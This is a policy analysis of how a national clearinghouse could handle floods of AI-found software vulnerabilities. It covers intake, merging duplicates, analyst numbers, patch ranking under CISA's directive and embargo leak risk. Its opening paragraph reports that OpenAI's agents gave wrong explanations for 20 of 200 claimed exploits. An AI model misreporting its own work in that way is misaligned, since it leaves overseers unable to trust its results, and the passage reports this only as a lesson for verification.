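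In an early run, the agents claimed 200 exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them worked through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one, so the agents' explanations were wrong. OpenAI then tightened its instructions and added a separate check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. A clearinghouse that only checked whether an attack succeeded would have filed those 20 under the wrong flaws and had no record of the flaws they actually used.

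Linux is also an easy case because anyone can read its code and run a copy in a virtual machine. CISA accepts reports about medical devices and industrial control systems too, and for some of these an analyst needs the physical device or an expert who has one. An automated system that reproduces three-quarters of its Linux candidates may reproduce far fewer for a device such as an insulin pump.

### Worthless reports

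OpenAI's researchers could check their model's work before anyone outside saw it, but curl's maintainers had to check reports from strangers themselves, and few of those reports described real vulnerabilities. Curl also used to pay a bounty for valid reports. A bounty gives anyone with a chatbot a reason to submit guesses, because a guess takes almost no effort to write and might earn money. A maintainer then has to spend hours disproving it.

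When curl cancelled the bounty, AI was also producing some of the best security research. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes this contrast and comes from a team whose AI system searches OpenSSL for flaws. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) The team's system had found three of the four flaws with 2025 numbers that OpenSSL announced that autumn. The average quality of reports has since improved, at least for Linux. The kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day, most of them legitimate, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*.

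It would be better to put reports with a working proof at the front of the queue, and have AI agents try to build one for the rest, than to refuse every report without one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar system, in which specialised agents judge each candidate flaw. OpenAI runs the project with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers found that the model made useful choices about which candidates were too weak to pursue. Refusing every report without a working proof would shift work back to the sender and stop most invented flaws, which have no such proof. But it would not stop reports of real bugs that do not matter for security, which seem to make up many of the Anthropic reports that curl rejected. It would also turn away people who can spot a dangerous mistake but cannot write an exploit.

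### Recognising two reports of the same flaw

Two reports are duplicates if they have the same root cause, meaning that one correction to the code would fix both. Titles and symptoms are a poor guide, because the same flaw can be described in different ways. One example is CVE-2026-98432, a kernel flaw that Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported. As Hackaday explains, the kernel releases a piece of memory while another processor core may still be reading it. If an attacker's data lands in that memory before the core finishes reading, the attacker can influence what the kernel does next. One finder might report a crash and another a way to take over the machine. The two reports could also name different parts of the kernel, because the damage appears wherever the kernel next uses the memory.

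A more reliable test uses the patch, which for this flaw is a four-line change that makes the kernel wait until every reader has finished. An analyst applies the patch to a test copy and runs the proof from the second report. If the proof worked before the patch and now fails, the two reports probably describe the same flaw. The analyst has to run the proof many times, because this attack depends on timing and often fails even on an unpatched machine.

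If one patch stops the proofs in two reports from working, the reports are probably duplicates, but not certainly, because a patch can block a proof without removing the flaw behind it. Suppose two flaws lie behind the same network feature, and the patch for one makes the kernel reject the kind of message that both proofs send. Both proofs stop working, but an attacker may be able to reach the second flaw by another route. If the clearinghouse has merged the cases, it will close both while nobody is working on the remaining flaw. Failing to merge two true duplicates only wastes a maintainer's time. It is therefore safer to link suspected duplicates, keep every original report, and close each one only after its own proof has failed for a reason that the analyst understands.

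In OpenAI's kernel search, 221 of the 1,169 exploits, or 19 per cent, were duplicates that used a flaw another exploit had already covered. The search also overlapped with other people's work. When it ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 distinct flaws already had patches in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches awaiting release, and people were reporting and discussing 299 in public, according to Help Net Security. If these groups do not overlap, they total 403 flaws, or 43 per cent. The share that other people found independently could be lower, since some of those reports may have been OpenAI's own. Hackaday reads the patch and discussion figures differently, as a count of other kernel flaws that people fixed or discussed in the same ten days.

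After merging, the clearinghouse has to find whoever can fix the flaw. This is easier inside one company, and OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal system that merges duplicates and gives every finding a verified owner. A national clearinghouse has no directory of owners, so it may have to trace a library's maintainer and then the makers of every product that contains the library. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* explains that CERT/CC can issue the CVE number if none of the affected makers can, or if it is unclear which of them should. A company under attack should use the existing channels for reporting incidents instead of the clearinghouse, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

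### How a report gets from Gold Eagle to VINCE

Published accounts differ on whether Gold Eagle is a separate platform. K&L Gates describes it as a separate platform from which selected reports go to VINCE, while GovCIO Media & Research places it within VINCE. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute gave Cybersecurity Dive a third account, in which VINCE itself receives the AI reports and then uses AI to rank them for CERT/CC.

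According to GovCIO, CISA called Gold Eagle "a powerful additional source of vulnerability reporting at scale" and mentioned new tools to support "the core VINCE platform". ExecutiveGov adds that Gold Eagle does the first sorting of reports. Only the reports that pass open a case in VINCE, so Gold Eagle is in effect a sorting stage before it. Accounts differ on whether this stage is part of VINCE, but they describe much the same order of steps.

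The last part of this path has since changed. On 17 September, CISA launched VINCE-NT, a replacement for VINCE that it hosts and manages itself (SC Media, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, though CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old VINCE. CISA now handles all its disclosure cases in VINCE-NT, so Gold Eagle's cases presumably open there too, but CERT/CC's notice about the change does not mention Gold Eagle.

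Ruggiero said in August that the ranked reports would go to CERT/CC's analysts. If they now go to VINCE-NT, CISA's reduced staff will have to handle them. The move to VINCE-NT also takes CISA's cases away from CERT/CC, a university centre whose independence was one of the better reasons for a firm to trust the arrangement.

The move to VINCE-NT also makes duplicate reports harder to find. CISA is transferring active cases and leaving inactive ones in the old system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). An analyst checking whether anyone reported a flaw two years ago will have to search both systems. CISA promises that the new one will have better tools for sorting reports and for handling cases that involve several software makers.

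### How many analysts this takes

Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC can afford enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months for an analyst. The government has not published the number of reports, so the following example uses assumed figures.

Suppose that 10,000 reports arrive each month, 40 per cent are duplicates, and 30 per cent of the remaining 6,000 are invalid. That leaves 4,200 real flaws. If an analyst can coordinate 40 cases a month, at four hours each, the clearinghouse would need 105 analysts. A team of 20 would close 800 cases a month, and its backlog would grow by 3,400. After a year, 40,800 cases would be waiting, which is more than four years' work for that team.

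But most flaws do not need a national coordinator. If a flaw affects one program with a maintainer who answers email, software can send the checked report straight to that maintainer. The analysts could then handle only the flaws that need coordination, such as a flaw in a library that hundreds of products contain. If those are a tenth of the total, 420 cases remain and 11 analysts are enough.

The table shows how far that result depends on the assumptions. It counts 160 working hours a month for each analyst.

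| What the analysts do (assumed figures) | Hours a month | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate all 4,200 real flaws, at 4 hours each | 16,800 | 105 |
| Coordinate only the 420 that need it, at 4 hours each | 1,680 | 11 |
| Coordinate those 420, at 12 hours each | 5,040 | 32 |
| Coordinate those 420 at 4 hours each, and spend half an hour checking each of the 6,000 distinct reports | 4,680 | 30 |

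The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because the flaws that need national coordination are also the ones that involve the most companies. The fourth row applies if people have to check the software's work. In either case, the clearinghouse would need well over 20 analysts. If the hundreds of thousands of cases that Gazlay of CISA mentioned meant 200,000 reports a year, every figure in the table would rise by two-thirds, taking the second row from 11 analysts to 18.

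Moussouris is therefore right that a small team could not coordinate everything. Such a team might manage if it took on only the cases that need coordination and could trust automated checking. She gave similar advice, telling Cybersecurity Dive "Don't boil the ocean" and urging the government to build capacity deliberately.

Narrowing the work also has drawbacks. The other 3,780 flaws still go to maintainers, many of whom already have more reports than they can handle. The software also has to correctly identify the tenth that need coordination. If it missed one in twenty of those, 21 flaws a month would each go to only one maintainer, and the other affected companies would not be told.

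Automated checking also costs money. OpenAI's $1,280 per flaw covered both finding the flaw and proving it, so checking alone should cost less. But even at a tenth of that sum, checking 6,000 reports a month would cost about $770,000, and the order that created Gold Eagle gave it no new money.

### How intake fails

A growing queue is the easiest failure to see, but the total number of reports is a poor measure of it because so many are duplicates. Better measures are how long the oldest unanswered report has been waiting and whether cases close faster than new ones arrive. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. If so, even a very large number of AI findings need not create a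 permanent backlog, at least for a project with as many contributors as Linux.

A clearinghouse can acknowledge a report quickly but take much longer to review it. In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain advised software makers to acknowledge reports within two or three business days (CISA, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*). In the old VINCE, a finder gets an email with a tracking number, and the report is marked "Pending" until the coordinators accept it (CERT/CC, *Case Handling*). That email meets the target even if nobody opens the report for months.

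Wrongly merged cases are harder to notice. The usual sign is that a finder's proof still works after the maintainer has released the patch, but somebody has to rerun the proof to find out. OpenAI retests each fix after installing it on its own systems. A clearinghouse could likewise rerun the proofs whenever it closes a merged case, and the share that still worked would show how often it had merged cases wrongly.

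Finders may also give up if nobody answers them. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. He sent nine emails and got no answer. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the attempts to reach CISA included an email to the contractor involved and a submission to a CISA platform meant for flaws in other people's products. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it. The agency later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

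Valadon praised CISA for publishing that account itself, and CISA said it was improving the channels. But there are more channels now than in May, and a finder has to choose between Gold Eagle, VINCE-NT, the old VINCE and a separate platform for flaws in federal agencies' own systems. Most finders will publish a flaw, sell it or forget about it rather than send nine emails. The clearinghouse's queue will then get shorter, which could be mistaken for progress. To check, its staff could ask maintainers how many serious reports reach them by other routes, and ask finders who no longer send reports why they stopped.

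## Deciding what to fix first and getting patches installed

Organisations patched about as many dangerous flaws in 2025 as in 2024, although they had far more to patch. Verizon's annual data breach study tracks the flaws that CISA lists as already used by attackers. Organisations fully patched 26 per cent of these in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024, while the typical organisation had 50 per cent more of them to deal with, SecurityWeek reports. At those rates, an organisation that patched 38 of 100 listed flaws in 2024 would have patched 39 of 150 in 2025, though this is a rough guide because it combines an overall rate with a median. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

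If people can install only about the same number of patches each year, a clearinghouse does more good by helping them choose the right ones than by sending them more.

### What each ranking method measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how much damage a flaw could do and how easy it would be to attack, on a scale from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which is still widely used, adds a harm score to an ease score. For a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component, the harm score is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity (whether the data is still correct) and availability, each rated 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The ease score is highest when an attacker can strike over the internet without a password, special conditions or a user's mistake. The worst flaw of this kind gets 5.9 for harm and 3.9 for ease, or 9.8 in total. Neither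 score accounts for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the software does for the people who run it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. A researcher at Cisco's security group Talos recommends it as a supplement to other methods, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026). It works better for large groups of flaws than for single ones. If 1,000 flaws each have a probability of 1 per cent, attackers will probably use about ten of them within the month, but the scores don't identify which ones. EPSS also depends on signals from the outside world. A flaw that only its finder and maintainer know about produces none, so EPSS is little help to a clearinghouse while a flaw is under embargo.

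CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (KEV) records flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 rule that created the list, gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months to fix those with CVE numbers from before 2021. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes only after an attack and can come late. Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that evidence of attacks often exists days, months or years before CISA lists a flaw, though his employer, VulnCheck, sells a competing list.

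Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) combines several kinds of evidence in a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to a decision instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC with CISA in 2019, and the two developed CISA's version a year later, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

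### Two flaws in CISA's decision tree

An analyst using the decision tree in CISA (2022) first checks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and, if not, whether a working method of exploiting it is public. The analyst then decides whether attackers could automate the attack and whether it would give them partial or total control. Finally, the analyst combines the software's importance to essential services and the possible harm to the public into one rating. The rating is "high" if the software directly provides an essential function, or if an attack could do irreversible harm, such as killing several people. It is "low" only if both the importance and the possible harm are minimal.

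Each flaw gets one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

The wolfSSL flaw gets a very different result from a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for the pair on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web). The following Tuesday, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that attackers were using them, though nobody knew how many attacks had succeeded.

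| | wolfSSL, April 2026 | PHP, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None | Active |
| Can an attacker automate it? | No | Yes (assumed) |
| Technical impact | Total | Total (assumed) |
| Effect on services and the public | High (assumed) | High (assumed) |
| Decision | Track* | Act |

CISA supplied the first three answers for wolfSSL. The tree puts the flaw on the normal schedule despite its severity score of 9.3, even if the software provides an essential function. The PHP result relies on assumptions about the attack, but it would fall from "Act" to "Attend" only if the attack were both hard to automate and limited to partial control.

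The answers can change even if the software hasn't. Anthropic published its full technical account of the wolfSSL flaw on 2 June, and an analyst who counts that as a public method of attack would move the flaw from "Track*" to "Attend".

AI makes the question about automation harder to answer. One reason CISA's guide gives for answering "no" is that a person may have to tailor the attack to each target, but an AI agent may be able to do that. Analysts cannot answer "unknown" either. They must choose the most reasonable assumption from past events, and attacks from before 2026 are a poor guide to what AI agents can do now. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. For wolfSSL, that assumption alone would change the decision to "Attend". The assumption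 is a sensible default for systems on the public internet, but if everyone applied it everywhere, the urgent group would grow and the ranking would be less useful.

### Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA turned a simpler version of the tree into a rule for federal agencies, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers civilian agencies in the executive branch but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to follow it only if their contracts require it. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score, according to Mascellino's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026).

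The deadline depends on four facts: whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control it gives. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives all 16 combinations:

| | Hard to automate, partial control | Hard to automate, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
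|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| On KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

An agency would have 14 days to fix the wolfSSL flaw on a system that faces the internet, but could leave it unfixed on an internal system until the next major upgrade. Under the assumptions above, the PHP flaws would get three days on either system. Flaws that AI has just found will not be on the KEV list, but under the table they can still get a three-day deadline before anyone has used them in an attack.

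"Check" means looking for signs that an attacker has already broken in, because a patch stops new attacks but does not remove an intruder. CISA's guidance tells agencies to save the contents of a computer's memory before patching, because that evidence disappears when the machine is switched off. Agencies should then finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw's listing, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

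Agencies can meet the short deadlines only because they can put off other work. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. A small agency that runs mostly public websites could have a much larger urgent share.

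The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. These gaps matter because the worst attacks often begin before a patch exists.

CISA says it publishes the answers about listing, automation and control for every CVE number, but Garrity found answers about automation and control for only 45.8 per cent. Agencies would have to work out the rest themselves. CISA's service for publishing these answers began in 2024, so older flaws may account for much of the gap. Gold Eagle could help close it by attaching the answers to each flaw it checks, since its staff will already have run the attack.

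Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP will impose matching rules on cloud companies from the same day and withdraw certification from any that still do not follow them after 7 March 2027.

### From the maintainer to the products

A patch usually starts with the maintainer, and its code may be only a few lines long. The maintainer also has to check that the change does not break anything else, and often has to rewrite it for older versions, whose code may be quite different. This rewriting, called backporting, is easy to neglect because it helps users who have not kept up to date, often including hospitals and factories.

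Many maintainers are already overloaded, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the backlog for the closure of some bug-report programmes. A clearinghouse could lend maintainers engineers to write tests, backport patches and stay afterwards to deal with any problems, or give them money to hire their own.

The makers of other products that use the vulnerable code then have to include the patch. Ubuntu took 15 days to release its corrected version of curl. A company that makes network routers has a harder job, because it must build new software for each model and test it on the hardware. It may have stopped supporting a model that thousands of people still use, or gone out of business. A clearinghouse cannot make a company support an old router, but it can list the products that contain the vulnerable code and tell owners which ones will never get a patch, so that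 owners can replace or disconnect them.

### Hospitals, water companies and old equipment

The last step, installing the patch, is up to the organisation that runs the software, and CISA's guide lists four reasons why it might be difficult. The system may have no built-in way to update, need an exceptional amount of downtime, work less well afterwards, or be subject to regulations that prevent the change. A water company's pump controller could easily have the first two problems, and its engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a patch.

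*NIS Investments 2025* (2026), a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that 28 per cent of organisations took more than three months to patch critical flaws. Half named patching as one of the main challenges in following the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. ENISA's 2026 comparison of sectors suggests that help would do the most good in health, water and rail, which are not well enough protected for their importance, while banking and electricity are among the best prepared (Paganini, *ENISA NIS360 2026*, 2026). CyberMaterial adds that old systems and tight budgets hold hospitals back, and that drug companies raise the health sector's average above the level of hospitals. Public administrations often take more than three months to patch, according to it-daily.

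Those results are for Europe, and a sector's average is a poor guide to a small American bank. But they are a reason for Gold Eagle not to start with financial firms, which is where K&L Gates expects it to start. A rural hospital would contribute fewer reports than a large bank but has much more to gain from help.

A clearinghouse could test patches for hospitals. Suppose that 500 hospitals run the same scheduling system and each spends eight hours testing a patch, a total of 4,000 hours. If one laboratory spent 80 hours on thorough tests and published the results, each hospital might need only an hour to check its own set-up, reducing the total to 580 hours. The saving would be smaller if the hospitals had customised their systems, and somebody would have to take responsibility for any problems the laboratory missed.

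If nobody can install a patch soon, a temporary protection can make an attack harder or impossible. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites during the PHP emergency. The directive allows for such measures. Taking a system off the public internet can extend the deadline for an unlisted flaw from three days to 60. It does not extend the deadline for a listed flaw that gives total control through an automated attack, because an intruder already inside the network could still exploit the flaw.

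Interim protections are hard for small organisations to apply because, according to CISA's guide, they tend to be more complex than patches and often need special work by the system's owner. A water company with one part-time technician needs instructions for its particular model of controller, and preferably someone to call. Many small organisations pay an outside firm to run their computers, so a clearinghouse could protect hundreds of them by making sure one such firm has the patch and knows how to install it. These firms are also attractive targets. It-daily describes how attackers used a remote-management tool to spread ransomware to a provider's customers.

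### Whether faster reporting helps

Attackers now often strike before there is a patch to install. The average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025, according to figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says that attackers gained entry through exploits in 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but does not regard AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches.

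Prompt patching is still worthwhile when the average time from patch to first attack is negative. Suppose attackers first use four flaws ten days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it. The average is minus seven days, yet prompt patching would have stopped every attack on four of the five. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. Even when some attackers use a flaw before it is patched, others usually follow after the patch. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch was ready in July 2025, and Help Net Security reports that three more used it afterwards.

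Faster reporting helps when attackers have already found a flaw, because the maintainer can start work sooner and operators can protect themselves in the meantime. In most other cases it saves little time. Anthropic reported the wolfSSL flaw on the day it logged it, and the patch took 13 days. If users then took the median 43 days to install it, the process would last 56 days, and faster reporting could not shorten it. Thousands of Anthropic's confirmed flaws have taken much longer to reach a maintainer, but many of those maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

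Faster reporting does even less for an organisation with a backlog. Suppose a hospital can install 20 patches a month but receives 30. After a year, 120 are waiting, which is six months' work. If staff install them in order of arrival, a patch that arrives ten days sooner waits ten more days in the queue. But if 1 per cent are urgent, as at the agency that CISA studied, the hospital gets about four urgent patches a year and can install each one immediately. It therefore gains more from knowing which four are urgent than from getting all 360 patches sooner.

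Releasing a patch quickly can also do harm. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which puts everyone who has not installed the patch at greater risk. If nobody else would have found the flaw, an earlier patch only makes that risk begin sooner. This argument for waiting was stronger when few people could find such flaws. In mid-2026, ENISA (2026) expected AI models that anyone can download to approach the abilities of the leading ones within nine to 12 months. Attackers would then be more likely to find the same flaws themselves, and slow reporting would give them more time to do so.

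## Deciding who is told, and when

A clearinghouse that holds an unpatched flaw has to decide whom to tell and how long to ask them to keep it secret. Each additional person who knows can help fix the flaw or prepare for the patch, but can also leak it. A longer embargo gives the maintainer more time to write a good patch, but also gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves.

### Labels, stages and deadlines

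Security teams mark the information they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of four main labels. TLP:RED restricts it to the named recipients. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it. TLP:GREEN lets them share it with a trusted community, and TLP:CLEAR with anyone, as Hackaday explains. A stricter version of AMBER, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes clients. The protocol dates from 1999 and is not legally binding, according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, so it depends on people choosing to follow it.

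The labels specify who may be told but not when the secrecy ends, so an embargo also needs an exact release time and someone with the authority to change it.

The usual way to limit leaks is to tell people in stages and give each group only what it needs at that point. A schedule for a flaw in a widely used library might look like this:

| Who | When | What they get | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | As soon as someone has confirmed the flaw | The full report, with the proof | RED |
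| Makers of products that contain the library | When the patch is ready, about a week before release | The patch and enough detail to test it | AMBER+STRICT |
| Operators of critical services | A day or two before release | The release time, the products affected and any temporary protection | AMBER+STRICT |
| The public | At release | The patch and advice on installing it, with the proof held back | CLEAR |

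The second stage matters because most people get open-source software from a distributor. The kernel's maintainers released a patch in mid-October 2026 for the Linux kernel flaw that Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported. On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main distributors, still listed their systems as vulnerable, according to Hackaday. By then the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen somebody scanning the internet for what looked like this flaw. Attackers had been able to read the patch for two weeks, while users of those systems had no fix to install.

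Developers can also tell the public when a patch is coming without describing the flaw. PHP's developers did this in November, when they announced that critical fixes would appear between 14:00 and 14:30 UTC on the 19th and withheld the technical details until then (Cybernews' *PHP security Groundhog Day* (2026)). This helps small organisations most, since they can make sure their one technician is at work. Attackers also learn which program to search, and this helps them more than it used to now that AI can do the searching.

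Deadlines stop a slow software maker from extending an embargo indefinitely. By default, CERT/CC discloses a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard. Under its 2025 policy, it waits another 30 days before publishing details if the maker patches in time, and allows only seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Among AI developers, Anthropic started with 90 days and will move to 30 for serious flaws in January 2027, while the policy OpenAI published in June 2025 left the timing open by default.

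A single deadline is easy to apply to thousands of reports, but some flaws take much longer to fix than others. The wolfSSL patch took 13 days and the curl patch 35, while a flaw in firmware that dozens of manufacturers have to rebuild could take far longer than 90 days. In their July guidance for software makers, CISA and its partner agencies accept a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a starting point for negotiation, without specifying a number of days. They warn that a long embargo may not reduce the risk, because attackers might find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

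### How long a secret lasts

A simple model puts rough numbers on that warning. Let r be the daily rate at which outsiders find the flaw independently, and l the daily rate at which any one recipient leaks it. With n recipients, the total daily risk is r + n·l, and the chance that an embargo survives for T days is:

exp(−(r + n·l)·T)

Suppose r is 0.002, or one chance in 500 each day, and l is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If ten recipients know, the daily risk is 0.0025. Over 90 days that adds up to 0.225, and exp(−0.225) is about 0.80, so the secret has about an 80 per cent chance of lasting. The table gives the results for other choices.

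| Recipients | Length | Daily rediscovery rate (assumed) | Chance that the embargo survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 days | 0.002 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90 days | 0.002 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 0.002 | 69% |
| 10 for 83 days, then 1,000 for 7 | 90 days | 0.002 | 56% |
| 10 | 90 days | 0.02 | 16% |
| 10 | 30 days | 0.02 | 54% |

Staged notice makes the secret more likely to hold. Telling a thousand recipients at the start leaves a 1 per cent chance of keeping the secret, while waiting until the last week to tell 990 of them raises that chance to 56 per cent.

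The last two rows show what happens if AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast. A 90-day embargo then usually fails even if few people are told. Cutting the list from ten recipients to none would raise the chance that the embargo holds only from 16 per cent to 17, while shortening it to 30 days would raise the chance to 54 per cent. Telling more people also matters less when rediscovery is faster. Leaks become a larger risk than rediscovery above 40 recipients at the lower rate, and above 400 at the higher rate.

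All of these rates are assumptions, and the model is simplified. It gives every recipient the same risk, although a large company may show the report to hundreds of staff and a careless recipient may forward it to people nobody has counted. It also keeps the risk constant over time, although the risk probably rises near the release date as more people handle the patch. Finally, it counts every rediscovery as a failure, although a friendly researcher who finds the flaw and reports it to the same maintainer only adds one member to the embargo. The secret is lost if a spy finds the flaw or steals the report, but the embargo may still appear intact.

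An embargo can also fail when one party publishes its fix early, even if nobody discusses the flaw. Hackaday describes a 16-year-old flaw in TianoCore EDK II, open-source code that nearly every maker of computer firmware builds on. The parties had agreed to keep the flaw secret until January, but AMI, one of those makers, posted its fix publicly before then. Once the researchers noticed, TianoCore had little choice but to publish a warning.

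The model's largest omission is the benefit of telling people. It includes the risk of adding a recipient but not what the recipient would do with the information. Telling a hosting company that can protect a million websites on the first day may be worth a small extra risk, while telling a company that only wants to write about the flaw is not.

### What studies found about rediscovery and publication

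Two studies from 2017 give very different rediscovery rates. In a study for RAND, a research institute, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, for flaws unknown to the software's makers. They checked public records to see when other people found the same flaws. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical collection within a year. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

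Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws are found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android alone, the figure reached 20 per cent within 90 days. That is a rate of about 0.0025 a day, slightly above the one assumed in the first rows of the table.

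The gap exists at least partly because the two teams studied different kinds of flaws. People who build exploits for long-term use prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, and the RAND team could not see rediscoveries that remained secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular software whose makers encourage reports and often pay for them, so many people were searching the same code. The flaws a clearinghouse handles will probably be more like the ones Herr's team studied.

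Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching, and there are signs that rediscovery is now much faster. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day search of the Linux kernel, other people had patched or publicly discussed at most 43 per cent of the flaws it found. If the true share were only a quarter of that, the daily rate would still be about 0.011, more than five times the assumed rate. People search the kernel unusually heavily, so the rate for an obscure library could still be low.

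AI also weakens the assumption that finders work independently. Two people who give the same model the same code are likely to get some of the same results, even if they have never been in contact. The rate of duplicate discoveries could fall again as maintainers fix the flaws that current models find easily, but people would then use newer models to look for the rest.

The best-known evidence on whether publishing flaws makes software companies act faster comes from a 2010 study by Ashish Arora and colleagues. Using flaws recorded by CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that disclosure multiplies a maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the median wait from 69 days to about 27. The result supports having deadlines, but it comes from an earlier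 period and may not apply to volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

In 2006 Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used decoy computers to study how disclosing and patching flaws affects attacks. Patched public flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or unpatched public ones. When a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, attacks rose sharply and then declined. Decoys probably undercount attacks on secret flaws, because analysts can count only the attacks they recognise. The sharp rise after a patch is more convincing, and the same thing happened on a much larger scale in October 2026.

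### The PHP leak

The two PHP flaws that led to emergency fixes that month had a long history. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data and switches to its clean-up code, which treats the unfinished data as complete. An attacker can use this to run programs on the server by sending a carefully constructed web request. The maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). In the second flaw, PHP keeps using data from a request after releasing the memory that held it.

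For two years, nobody had treated the problem as dangerous. Then three teams were working on it within two weeks. On 11 August the security firm Calif showed the maintainers how to turn it into an attack, and OpenAI independently traced the same cause. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* recounts that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings five days later.

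PHP's maintainers planned to release the patch at 14:00 UTC on 22 October and gave it to Linux distributors early. At about 15:00 on 20 October, after ten weeks of secrecy, the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread online, according to the PHP Foundation's timeline in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). One of the first posts came from a self-employed consultant on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who wanted other PHP users to be ready. The consultant later apologised and said that a contact had told them there was no embargo, and that somebody else had told the contact the same thing (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). At least two people had passed on the news without its restriction. If they were retelling it instead of forwarding the original message, a label at the top of that message would not have prevented this.

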